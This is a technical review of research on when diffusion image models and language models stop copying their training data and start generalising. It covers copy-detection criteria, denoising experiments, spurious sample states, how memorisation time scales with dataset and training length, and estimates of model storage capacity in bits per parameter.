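Researchers found the change from copying to generalising in image models three years before Pham and colleagues reported it for text. They trained similar networks on increasingly large sets of images and recorded when the networks stopped reproducing them. They all found the change, but at very different dataset sizes, partly because they defined it differently.

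### Counting copies among generated images

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, concluded that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fit every training label and still label new images well. Yoon and colleagues suspected that a diffusion model generalises because it has failed to memorise, which happens when there are many training images and the network is comparatively narrow.

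They counted a generated image x as a copy if

d(x, nearest training image) < ⅓ · d(x, second-nearest training image)

where d is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. A new picture is usually almost as close to its second-nearest training image as to its nearest, whereas a copy is far closer to one than to any other. In practice, a ratio of one third agreed well with what people regard as a copy.

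Using a ratio avoids having to choose an absolute distance threshold, but if the training set contains the same photograph twice, the test misses a perfect copy because it is equally close to both. The test also becomes stricter as the training set grows. A picture at distances of 3 and 10 from its two nearest training images counts as a copy, but it would no longer count if an image at a distance of 8 were added to the training set.

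In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) applied this test to CIFAR-10, generating 10,000 images with each network. A network trained on all 50,000 photographs produced no copies. In longer training runs on smaller sets, the share of copies in the output fell gradually as the set grew, from about 92% with 1,000 photographs to 61% with 2,000 and roughly 10% with 5,000. Gu and colleagues define a network's "effective model memorization" as the largest training set at which at least 90% of its output consists of copies, which here is about 1,000 photographs.

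Labels can greatly change the training-set size at which copying declines. Gu and colleagues labelled 5,000 photographs at random, regardless of content, and had the network generate images for a given label. About 10% of the output was copied when all the photographs shared one label, and more than 90% when there were 1,000 different labels. With 50,000 photographs, each with its own label, more than 65% of the output was copied, compared with none for a network trained without labels. A likely reason is that 1,000 labels split 5,000 photographs into groups of about five, so the network in effect learns many tiny training sets. The total number of training images can therefore be a poor guide to copying in a model that generates images on request.

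Training on a huge dataset doesn't prevent a model from copying a small dataset it is later fine-tuned on. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on photographs of ten kinds of object, with prompts that named the object. After fine-tuning on 400 photographs, 47% of the images it generated were copied from them. The share was 0.2% with 2,000 photographs.

### Denoising training and test images

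In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most resembles token recovery. They trained networks of 7.6 million parameters on 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each 80 × 80 pixels. They then added noise to training and test faces, used each network to remove it in a single pass, and compared the results with the originals.

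Their score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / mean squared error)

where R is the full range from black to white. If R is 1 and the pixels are typically wrong by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20. A PSNR of 30 means that the squared error is ten times smaller.

The network trained on a single face restored that face well, and its score improved steadily as the noise became lighter. It did badly on test faces at every noise level. A network that replaced any input with the stored face would behave this way, because its error on a test face would be the difference between the two faces, which doesn't depend on the noise.

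Even complete memorisation doesn't give these networks a perfect score. They contain no additive constants, so doubling the brightness of the input doubles the brightness of the output, and they can't return the same picture whatever the input. A network that has memorised a single face can at best estimate how bright to make it. This divides the noisy image's squared error by the number of pixels, 6,400, which raises its score by 38 decibels.

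As the number of training faces grew, scores generally fell on training faces and rose on test faces. At 1,000 faces, the test score had begun to improve, mainly when the noise was light. At 100,000, the training and test scores were nearly the same at every noise level. The recovery rates for text changed in the same way.

Denoising error is also directly related to the quality of the whole model. If p is the true distribution of images and p_θ is the model's, Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that

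D(p ‖ p_θ) ≤ ∫ [E_θ(σ) − E*(σ)] · σ⁻³ dσ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. E_θ(σ) is the network's mean squared error when the noise has standard deviation σ, and E*(σ) is the error of the best possible denoiser. A network that denoises as well as possible at every noise level has therefore learned the true distribution. The factor σ⁻³ gives errors at low noise the most weight, since the same excess error counts 1,000 times as much at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1. Nobody knows the best possible error for real photographs, so equal training and test scores rule out overfitting but don't show how close the network is to the true distribution.

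### Networks trained on separate images

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then trained pairs of networks on sets of faces with no images in common. They first removed near-duplicates so that the same photograph could not end up in both sets. Each network in a pair generated an image from the same starting noise.

With up to 100 faces in each training set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the output resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either set. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than equal average scores, because two networks with no training images in common would be unlikely to generate nearly the same new face unless both had learned it from what the two sets share.

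From some starting points, the two networks diverged about halfway through generation and produced different faces. But the general result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a different type of network with only 700,000 parameters. Two sets of 20,000 small bedroom images were enough for that network. With 100 training images of bedrooms, the output was a patchwork of those images, much like the mosaics that Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory predicts.

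Two networks can also agree because they make the same mistakes. To test for this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues first examined how a trained network removes noise. Its output can be written as

f(y) = Σ_k λ_k · ⟨y, e_k⟩ · e_k

where y is the noisy image, each e_k is a pattern, and ⟨y, e_k⟩ is the amount of that pattern in y. The network keeps patterns whose factor λ_k is near 1 and suppresses those whose factor is near 0. Both the patterns and the factors depend on the image. The patterns look like ripples that run along the edges of objects and across smooth areas, which is what "geometry-adaptive harmonic" means in the paper's title.

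Such patterns are close to ideal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders. Mathematicians know how quickly the best possible error on these images falls as the noise becomes lighter, and the networks nearly matched that rate. They did less well on pictures of a single disc, which can be described completely by five numbers giving the disc's position, its size and two brightness levels. The networks kept ripples in these pictures that an ideal denoiser would have removed.

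Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random order for every face. In principle this makes the task no harder, because a denoiser could unscramble each face, clean it and scramble it again, but the networks did much worse than on ordinary faces. The networks generalise well from 100,000 ordinary faces partly because their design suits photographs, so we can't use this number to estimate how many sentences a transformer needs.

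### Samples that recur without being copies

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied the middle of the transition in more detail. Hopfield networks that store too many patterns develop spurious states, which are attractors that nobody stored, and the team expected image models to do the same. They used four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and LSUN-Church (photographs of churches). Following Yoon and colleagues, they first trained on 500 images and kept doubling the number to locate the transition. In all, they trained networks at 38 training-set sizes per collection, from 2 images to the full set, most of them inside the transition.

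With each network, they generated four times as many images as its training set contained. For every generated image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image and the distance to the nearest other generated image. Two thresholds, δ_m for the first distance and δ_s for the second, then divide the output into three types:

| Type | Within δ_m of a training image? | Within δ_s of another generated image? |
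|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Either |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

If an image has a basin of attraction, the model should generate it repeatedly in a large enough sample. One network trained on Fashion-MNIST repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

Spurious samples were most common at 7,724 training images for Fashion-MNIST, 5,862 for CIFAR-10 and 4,896 for LSUN-Church. For MNIST, the peak came slightly below 21,379 images. Each peak fell between the range of training-set sizes where copies dominated and the range where new images did.

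These results depend on where the thresholds lie. Each set of distances tends to form two clusters, and Pham, Raya and colleagues placed the threshold between them by eye, adjusting it for each training-set size after looking at borderline images. For Fashion-MNIST, they concede that the clusters of distances between generated images may not be clearly separate.

The measured share of spurious samples also depends on how many images the experimenter generates. At the CIFAR-10 peak, doubling the output raised the share from about 4% to about 6%. Suppose a model generates a particular spurious image once in 50,000 attempts. In an output of 23,448 images (four times 5,862), a sample of that image has a 37% chance of having a duplicate. In an output twice as large, the chance is 61%. The method counts samples without duplicates as generalised, so it underestimates the number of spurious samples.

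Pham, Raya and colleagues interpret the decline after the peak as isolated attractors giving way to a continuous surface of possible images. But the decline could also occur because the number of spurious attractors grows so quickly that generation rarely reaches the same one twice. We can't distinguish these explanations from duplicates alone, so the size of the basins matters.

Samples of the "generalised" type must be novel but need not be realistic, so random noise would qualify. The examples that Pham, Raya and colleagues show look like real images, but the count doesn't measure realism.

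Their theoretical argument starts from the exact minimiser of the training loss. With two training points ξ₁ and ξ₂, its energy has the same form as that of a modern relative of Hopfield's network:

E(x) = −(1/β) · log(e^(−β‖x − ξ₁‖²) + e^(−β‖x − ξ₂‖²))

where β is larger when there is less noise. Under light noise, there is a separate hollow at each point. When the standard deviation of the noise exceeds half the distance between the points, the two merge into a single hollow midway, where there is no training example.

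This explains how a blend can become an attractor during generation, but not why it remains at the end, because the exact solution always finishes at a training example. Spurious samples in the final output must therefore occur because trained networks only approximate the exact solution. In a thesis chapter based on this work, which also appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Pham states that the experiments don't prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

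Partway through the transition, one network generates both copies and new images, which limits the claim that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive. Kaiser et al. (2026) note that many works have found this exclusivity in diffusion models. It holds for a single image, which is either a copy or not, and describes both ends of the transition fairly well.

### The size of the basins

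To measure basins, Pham, Raya and colleagues found the largest amount of noise from which a network could still recover a picture in at least 80% of attempts. They took the distance R between the picture and its noisy version as the radius of the basin, and calculated the volume of a ball with that radius:

V = π^(N/2) / Γ(N/2 + 1) · R^N

where N is the count of numbers in the picture and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, N is 3,072, so a radius 10% larger gives a volume about 10¹²⁷ times larger. They therefore report the logarithm of the volume. A real basin is unlikely to be a perfect ball, so the ranking of the volumes is more reliable than their values.

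Memorised samples generally had the largest basins early in the transition, followed by spurious samples. Generalised samples had much smaller basins. As the training set grew, the basins of memorised samples shrank towards the size of the spurious ones. This supports the view that spurious samples are real attractors and not coincidental duplicates. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Pham, Raya and colleagues tested at most 512 samples of each type and chose those with the smallest distances first, which are the clearest cases for the memorised and spurious types.

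They also measured how steeply the energy rises around each sample. It generally rose more steeply around copies and spurious samples than around new images, but on CIFAR-10 the values for the three types overlapped heavily throughout the transition. In Stable Diffusion, they found a few prompts that produced much the same picture from four different starting points, even though the picture differed from the training image in details such as the colour of the curtains. These could be spurious states in a large model, but the examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such states are.

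### Larger networks change later

Pham, Raya and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of different widths, where width is the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in the first layer.

| Collection | Width | Parameters (millions) | Training images at the spurious peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 8.9 | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 35.7 | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 64 | 27.4 | 4,862 |
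| LSUN-Church | 96 | 61.7 | 4,896 |
| LSUN-Church | 128 | 109.7 | about 6,100 |

Quadrupling the number of parameters increased the training-set size at the peak by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 but only about 1.25 for churches. The peaks for the two narrower church networks are much closer together than the training-set sizes tested, so the difference between them is not meaningful. A larger network delays the transition, but these results give no fixed ratio of images to parameters.

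Gu and colleagues found a stronger effect. Increasing the network's width from 128 to 320 gave it about six times as many parameters, and the largest training set at which it still produced 90% copies grew from about 1,000 photographs to about 5,000. Depth had a less consistent effect. Adding layers increased memorisation at first and then reduced it, and for a deep network with 138 million parameters the largest such set was only between 1,000 and 2,000 photographs. The network's design also mattered. When two common versions were trained on the same 1,000 photographs, one produced over 90% copies and the other about 45%. Pham and colleagues increased the width and depth of their language models together, so their results can't show which of the two delayed the transition to generalisation.

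Image size also matters. Gu and colleagues kept the network unchanged and found that the 90% limit rose from about 1,000 photographs at 32 × 32 pixels to just over 4,000 at 16 × 16 and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. The first two sets contain about a million pixels each and the third about half a million, roughly as we would expect if the network could store only a limited amount of data.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks needed more training images to generalise at higher resolutions, which appears to be the opposite result. But they also gave the network about four times as many parameters each time they doubled the image width, which by itself would delay the transition to generalisation. Even so, the number of images needed grew more slowly than the number of pixels.

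### What differs for text

The image studies either count copies among pictures generated from noise or measure the error after denoising a known picture. Token recovery resembles the second approach but counts only exact matches, so "ship" in place of "ferry" is a complete failure, whereas a pixel that is 1% too bright adds almost nothing to a squared error. When two pictures are both plausible, an image network can also reduce its error by returning a blurred average of them, but two words have no average. A recovery rate of 50% on text therefore doesn't mean that a language model has learned less than an image model whose restored faces look good.

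Even among image models, the location of the transition depends heavily on the criterion. On CIFAR-10, with networks of the same width, Gu and colleagues found that near-complete copying ended at about 1,000 training images, while Pham, Raya and colleagues found that spurious samples peaked at 5,862. Their training settings differed, but the two numbers also describe different stages. The transition point for text, defined as the last training fraction with perfect recovery, is closer to the point Gu and colleagues measured.

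The image and language studies also describe unseen examples differently. New images had very small basins, while Pham and colleagues describe unseen sentences as having become stable attractors. But the standard for images was much stricter. An image had to return almost unchanged, whereas the smallest language model restored only about half of the corrupted tokens in unseen text. Judged as strictly as images, unseen sentences might have very small basins too.

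The test with separate training sets would also be valuable for text, but the released language models can't be used for it because each training set contains all the smaller ones. Two new models trained on separate halves of the corpus could repair the same damaged held-out sentences, always choosing the most probable token. If they chose the same wrong words as well as the same right ones, they would have learned much the same distribution. Comparing the two models' repairs would also give some credit to valid rewordings, which exact recovery does not.

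Nobody seems to have published a search for a spurious phase in text. Pham and colleagues measured recovery, entropy and perplexity, which can't be used to detect one because they don't involve comparing generated sequences with each other. Perplexity was highest at intermediate training fractions. The models may have been repeating awkward blends of training sentences, but ordinary mistakes would also raise perplexity.

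A search could begin with the 100,000 sequences generated with each model. That is at least four times the size of the training set only for sets of up to about 25,000 sentences, or 0.08% of the corpus, and the Medium model still restored its training text perfectly when trained on nearly that many. The same ratio for the full corpus of about 30 million sentences would require 120 million sequences. The search would also need a baseline, because people repeat stock sentences, and a model that has learned English should repeat them about as often.

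## How training time moves the transition

The image experiments mostly varied the number of training pictures and examined each network only after training. In 2025, two independent groups followed networks throughout training. They found that a network trained on a fixed set of images can generate new ones for a long time and then start copying from the set. The dataset size at which copying gives way to generalisation therefore depends on when training stops. In the LM1B experiment, every model trained for one million steps.

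### Good samples first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Tony Bonnaire, Raphaël Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to grey. The main network had 4 million parameters. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted copies using Yoon and colleagues' test, which compares an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones as a group. A lower FID means a closer match.

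The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The memorisation time, the number of steps after which copies begin to appear, grew in proportion to the number n of training images:

memorisation time ≈ 300 · n steps

According to the formula, a network trained on 1,024 images starts copying them after about 307,000 steps. A network trained on that many produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps copies made up 47% of its output. With 32,768 images, the formula gives 9.8 million steps, so the network generates good new images for a very long time before it starts copying. With fewer than about 330 images there is no such period, because copying starts before the samples become good.

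Doubling the network's width halved both the training time needed to produce good samples and the time to memorisation. The smallest training set that allowed a period of generalisation therefore hardly changed for networks between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

Bonnaire and colleagues also argue that above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, the model never starts copying. Their image experiments can't establish this. In the longest run, on 32,768 images, training and test losses stayed close together for all 11 million steps. But the formula predicts that copying starts at 9.8 million steps, and the run ended too soon after that to show whether copying was absent or only delayed. The better evidence comes from a model they could solve mathematically.

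Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in networks of about 500 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. They defined the memorisation time as the step at which the gap between held-out and training loss passes a fixed threshold. From training sets of up to 2,048 photographs, they predicted the memorisation time for a set of 16,384 photographs to within 12%.

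They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. From the same starting noise, the two networks generated nearly identical pictures until the memorisation time, after which each network's pictures became more like its own training faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had seen clear agreement on faces only with 100,000 images in each set, but they compared networks at the end of training. Stopping training early seems to provide some of the benefit of a much larger dataset.

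### Why copying takes longer with more data

The solvable model of Bonnaire and colleagues is a network with two layers. The first layer multiplies the noisy input by fixed random numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, which gives p features. Only the second layer is trained, and it combines the features into an estimate of the noise. Each data point is a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

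Because the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, training splits into independent directions, each of which learns at its own constant rate λ. After a training time τ, the remaining error in a direction is

error(τ) = error(0) · e^(−λτ)

When p is much larger than n, and both are much larger than d, the model learns about d of the directions quickly, at a rate that doesn't depend on n. These capture the true distribution. It learns another n slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/n. These capture what is specific to the training examples. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

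Suppose the fast rate is 1 and the slow rate is 0.01. At τ = 5, the fast directions have less than 1% of their error left, while the slow ones still have 95%. The slow directions take until τ = 500 to reduce their error by the same proportion, or until τ = 1,000 if the training set is twice as large. Once n exceeds p, the network has too few adjustable features to represent the exact minimiser of the training loss, so it can't copy its training set however long it trains, although it still overfits to some extent.

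Favero and colleagues give a more general argument for the slow rate. To copy, a network has to learn a correction around each training example that pulls nearby inputs towards it. Only inputs close to that example reveal the need for the correction, and each example supplies only 1/n of the training loss. The pressure to learn the correction therefore weakens as the dataset grows. For kernel methods, which label or repair an input by comparing it with the training inputs, they derive a lower limit:

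memorisation time ≥ constant · n / σ^ν

Here σ is the noise level, assumed to be small. The value of ν depends on how smooth the kernel is, and is 1 for one standard approximation of a neural network and 2 for random features like those of Bonnaire and colleagues. The derivation doesn't cover a real transformer, but small networks that learned their own features followed the same rule in simulations.

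By the same argument, an example that appears 100 times in the training set supplies 100/n of the loss, so the network should learn to copy it about 100 times sooner than one that appears once. A model could then reproduce a few repeated passages long before it copies anything else.

### Characters from Wikipedia and strings from a grammar

Favero and colleagues extended the work to text by training a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters on text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to plain letters and spaces. Each character was one token. The training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 sequences of 256 characters, and even the largest contained less text than the smallest LM1B set.

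At regular points in training, they generated 1,024 sequences, found the training sequence nearest to each, and recorded the share of characters that matched position by position. Even two unrelated English texts match in about 8% of positions, mostly on spaces and common letters. The score also penalises a copy with one extra letter near the start, since every later character is out of place.

The model's loss on held-out text first fell, then rose suddenly, and the model began to produce near-exact copies of training text, with misspellings such as "redublican patty". The memorisation time was again nearly proportional to the size of the training set. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), includes these experiments and describes them as the first demonstration of memorisation in a language diffusion model.

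The other experiment on discrete data also used uniform noise, like the LM1B models, but its data were strings from an artificial grammar. Each string starts as one of 16 symbols. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, and two more rounds of replacement turn the pair into eight tokens. Every symbol has four equally likely rules. The grammar allows 16 × 4⁷ strings, or 262,144, and only one in 16,384 random strings of eight tokens is valid, so a network that produces mostly valid strings must have learned the rules or copied training strings.

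Earlier theory by the same group estimates that learning all the rules takes about

v · m^(L+1)

examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of rounds. Here that is 16 × 4⁴, or 4,096. With 256 training strings, the network produced valid strings only when it copied them. With 4,096 or 16,384, its share of invalid strings fell below 15% before copying began, so it had a period of real generalisation. The memorisation time was proportional to the number of training strings throughout.

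The copy count in this experiment can include strings that the network did not memorise. A network that had learned the grammar perfectly would still produce one of the 16,384 training strings about 6% of the time, because the grammar allows so few strings.

A deeper grammar, with five rounds and three rules per symbol, needs about 12,000 examples by the same formula. When Favero trained a network on only 1,024, it learned the rules for short stretches of the string, but it generated strings that obeyed the rules throughout only once it had begun to copy. Full generalisation therefore requires enough data to show the deeper structure, not just a long training period before copying begins. Something similar may explain the awkward sentences from the LM1B models in the middle of the range, although nobody has checked whether those sentences are correct over short stretches but not as a whole.

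### Sweeps over the training settings

Marion and Wu (May 2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time. They defined the memorisation time as the step at which test loss separates from training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the losses separate before copies appear, so this definition gives a somewhat earlier time than counting copies would.

| Setting | Range | Memorisation time | Best quality before copying |
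|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Proportional to the number of images | Better with more images |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | Shorter for larger networks | Better for larger networks |
| Batch size (images per step) | 16 to 128 | Inversely proportional to batch size | Better with smaller batches |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Less than proportionally shorter at higher rates | Better at higher rates |

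More data and more parameters have opposite effects on copying but the same effect on quality. Marion and Wu conclude that the ratio of network size to dataset size can't explain both copying and quality.

The batch-size result conflicts with the other two studies. If doubling the batch halves the number of steps before copying starts, the onset of copying depends on how many times the network has seen each image. Bonnaire and colleagues reject this explanation. They trained networks on 128 to 512 faces and used the whole training set in every step, so after the same number of steps, every network had seen each of its images the same number of times. The networks with more images still took proportionally longer to start copying. Favero and colleagues found that in small networks, batch size made almost no difference to the number of steps.

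Both results could be right for the batch sizes tested. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which direction to adjust the network in. This helps a lot when the batch is 16 images, but very little when the estimate is already accurate. The optimisers also differed. Marion and Wu used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, while Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum for their face experiments. All the LM1B models used the same batch size, so under either result their memorisation time should be proportional to the amount of text.

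### An unexpected double descent

In Marion and Wu's experiment, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. They had expected the distance to fall while the network generalised and rise when it began to copy. The double descent appeared in both FID and another distance, against both training and test images.

In the middle of this curve, the network had a low training loss but generated images far from the real distribution. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned to remove heavy and light noise at different speeds, but when they split the loss by noise level they found no meaningful pattern. They saw no double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may depend on the dataset. They see signs of it in the published curves of Bonnaire and colleagues, particularly for 1,024 faces.

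The perplexity of the LM1B models has a similar hump, but it appears as the training set grows rather than as training goes on. The two humps could have the same cause if behaviour depends mainly on the number of steps per training example, because that ratio changes both when the dataset grows at a fixed number of steps and when training continues on a fixed dataset. Perplexity was not recorded during training in the LM1B experiment, so for now the humps are only known to look alike.

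### Is it settled why practical models rarely copy?

Marion and Wu consider the question "largely resolved" because memorisation time grows with the dataset, exceeds any reasonable training budget when the dataset is large, and is much longer than developers actually train. Marion and Wu want researchers to study what a model learns before it starts copying instead of continuing to work on this question.

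This is a good explanation for large networks trained on large datasets, but it can't be the only one. The Tiny language model has too few parameters to store the LM1B corpus, so no amount of training would make it copy the whole corpus. The solvable model has the same kind of limit at n = p. Training time matters only below that limit, and for most real networks nobody knows where the limit is.

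The patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli uses a network's architecture to predict, quite accurately, which new images it generates early in training. This is compatible with the memorisation time, which measures how long the network can keep generating new images as training continues. Marion and Wu tested only one type of network because they consider fair comparisons between architectures difficult, so we can't tell from their sweeps how much architecture changes the memorisation time.

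Their account also covers only typical training examples. Developers worried about privacy or copyright may care more about the few examples that appear hundreds of times in the data, and the memorisation time for those could be short even in a very large dataset.

### How often the LM1B models saw their text

Each LM1B model was trained on 512 million sequences, counting repeats. The number of passes through the training set depends on how many sequences the text fills. Pham and colleagues don't specify how they divided the text, and the sequence length could be either 128 or 1,024 tokens.

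| Division of the text | Sequences in the full corpus | Passes, full corpus | Passes, 0.0719% | Passes, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per sequence | 30 million | 17 | 24,000 | 170,000 |
| Joined sentences, 128 tokens | 7 million | 73 | 100,000 | 730,000 |
| Joined sentences, 1,024 tokens | 875,000 | 585 | 810,000 | 5.9 million |

In every case, the models with the least data were trained on each sentence 10,000 times as often as the models with the most. Holding the number of training steps fixed was a sensible choice, but it meant that repetition fell as the amount of text grew.

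We can't infer from the image studies how many passes a language model needs before it copies, because their figures differ too much. The main network of Bonnaire and colleagues began to copy after roughly 150,000 passes on its larger training sets. The CIFAR-10 network of Favero and colleagues had begun to copy 16,384 photographs within about 2,000 passes. Favero's network was far larger and used Adam, which greatly shortened the memorisation time when Bonnaire and colleagues tested it in a simpler task.

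The LM1B results give an upper limit on how long the Medium model needs to begin copying. When trained on 0.0719% of the corpus, it restored its training text exactly, so it must have begun to copy within a million steps. If memorisation time is proportional to dataset size, Medium would begin to copy the full corpus after at most 1.4 billion steps, provided it had the capacity to store the text. It trained on the full corpus for less than a thousandth of that, so its failure to copy is weak evidence that it lacked capacity.

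### Capacity or time?

In larger image networks the transition occurs at a larger training set size, which Pham attributes to their greater memory capacity. Training time could also explain this, because a wider network starts copying its training samples sooner and so can memorise a larger dataset in a fixed number of steps. The Medium language model also makes the transition at a larger training set size, which is consistent with either explanation.

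The size of the delay could help separate them. Medium is four times as wide as Tiny, so if the width rule of Bonnaire and colleagues held for these models, Medium's transition would come at about four times as much text. If capacity were the limit and grew in proportion to parameters, the factor would be about 16, or 40 if only the processing layers count. The 54 training fractions are close enough together to distinguish a factor of 4 from one of 16. But Medium is also three times as deep as Tiny, and nobody has tested the width rule in language models.

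For images, the evidence is mixed on whether the delay grows in proportion to the network's width or its number of parameters. Pham, Raya and colleagues found a delay on CIFAR-10 of a factor of 2.3 for twice the width, which is close to the increase in width. Gu and colleagues found a fivefold delay for 2.5 times the width, which is closer to the increase in parameters.

A more direct test is to resume training the language models that Pham and colleagues released. Their learning rate was constant after warm-up, so a resumed run would continue as if it had never stopped. If training time determines where the transition falls, three million further steps should move it to four times as much text. A model whose transition now lies at 0.2% of the corpus would restore its training text perfectly up to about 0.8%. If capacity determines the transition, it should stay roughly where it is.

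Tiny is the best model to start with because it takes little compute to train and should reach its capacity first. Even if it used every bit of its parameters for storage, it could hold only about 15% of the compressed corpus, so its transition can't move beyond that point and will probably stop well short of it. For Medium, the same calculation doesn't rule out a transition even at the full corpus.

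If longer training does not move the transition, limited capacity is not necessarily the cause. The constant learning rate may be too high for the model to settle into the narrow valley around the exact minimiser, and dropout may also hinder this. Repeating the longer run with a lower learning rate and no dropout would test both explanations.

The released files all date from step 1,000,000, so they can't show what the models did earlier. The models trained on very little text, which overwrite held-out sentences, may never have learned anything general about English, or they may have learned something and lost it as they began to copy. The text8 model improved on held-out text before it got worse, which favours the second possibility. One could test this by retraining a Tiny model on 0.0719% of the corpus, saving it every few thousand steps and measuring held-out recovery each time. If the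 model lost what it had learned, held-out recovery would rise at first and fall after the memorisation time.

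## How much text autoregressive language models can store

If capacity limits memorisation in the LM1B experiment, the transition should begin roughly where the training text exceeds what the model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* and estimate that GPT-type autoregressive models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

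### Counting memory in bits

A model can output a training passage without having memorised it. A model that can do arithmetic will answer "What is 2 to the power of 100?" correctly whether or not the question was in its training set. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the data distribution.

The comparison relies on compression. A model that assigns a passage the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction gives a shorter code. If p(x) is the trained model's probability for passage x and r(x) is the reference model's, then

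unintended memorisation of x = log₂ max(p(x), r(x)) − log₂ r(x)

If the reference model needs 250 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 40, the trained model has memorised 210 bits about that passage. If the trained model needs 260 bits, the memorised amount is zero, because the encoder can use whichever model gives the shorter code. In the arithmetic example, a good reference model also needs few bits to encode the answer, so almost nothing counts as memorised. With a weak reference model, ordinary knowledge of English would be counted as memorisation of the passage.

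### The measurement on random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 bits. If a model could encode a training string in fewer than 704 bits, the difference had to come from memorisation. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps each.

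The models stored small training sets completely. As the number of strings grew, the total information they stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Past that point, doubling the number of strings roughly halved what a model stored about each one. The maximum was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, with a best fit of 3.64 bits per parameter.

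Most of a parameter's numerical precision doesn't contribute to storage. Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The estimate also predicted how much a model would store when the string length or vocabulary changed, with an average error below 2%.

These figures are lower bounds, since models might store more with longer or better training. In one series of runs designed to measure capacity, models stored about 3.6 million bits from most training sets. They stored less from the two largest sets, with 2.95 million bits from 4 million strings and 1.98 million bits from 8 million strings. Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have brought both results closer to capacity.

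The number of bits per parameter also depends on what the model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the random-string test to adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the main model stays unchanged. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one model, again as a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter when transformers memorise random labels. A range of 0.8 to 3.6 is therefore safer for rough predictions than any single value.

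### What happens when real text exceeds capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a public collection of web text, cut into passages of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates a second time because cutting the text had made 1% to 2% of the passages identical.

Loss on held-out text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common. This fits the LM1B models, whose held-out recovery began to rise at about the point where training recovery began to fall.

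In another test, which closely resembles token recovery, Morris and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 32. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the share completed fell, then levelled off above zero at almost exactly the share of held-out passages that the models could complete. The successes on these large training sets without duplicates therefore came from good prediction rather than memorisation.

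A model can retain traces of passages it fails to complete. Morris and colleagues also tried to distinguish training passages from unseen ones by their loss alone. In some cases this method scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though the model completed none of the training passages. The traces fade as the dataset grows. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.96 with 19 million training passages to 0.55 with 171 million.

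In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute the idea that generalisation starts only when a model's memory is full. They trained small autoregressive models on six-token strings from an artificial grammar with 60 tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits if every token is treated as equally likely, but only 20.9 bits for a model that knows the grammar. Perfect generalisation therefore saves 14.5 bits per string, whether or not the string was in the training data.

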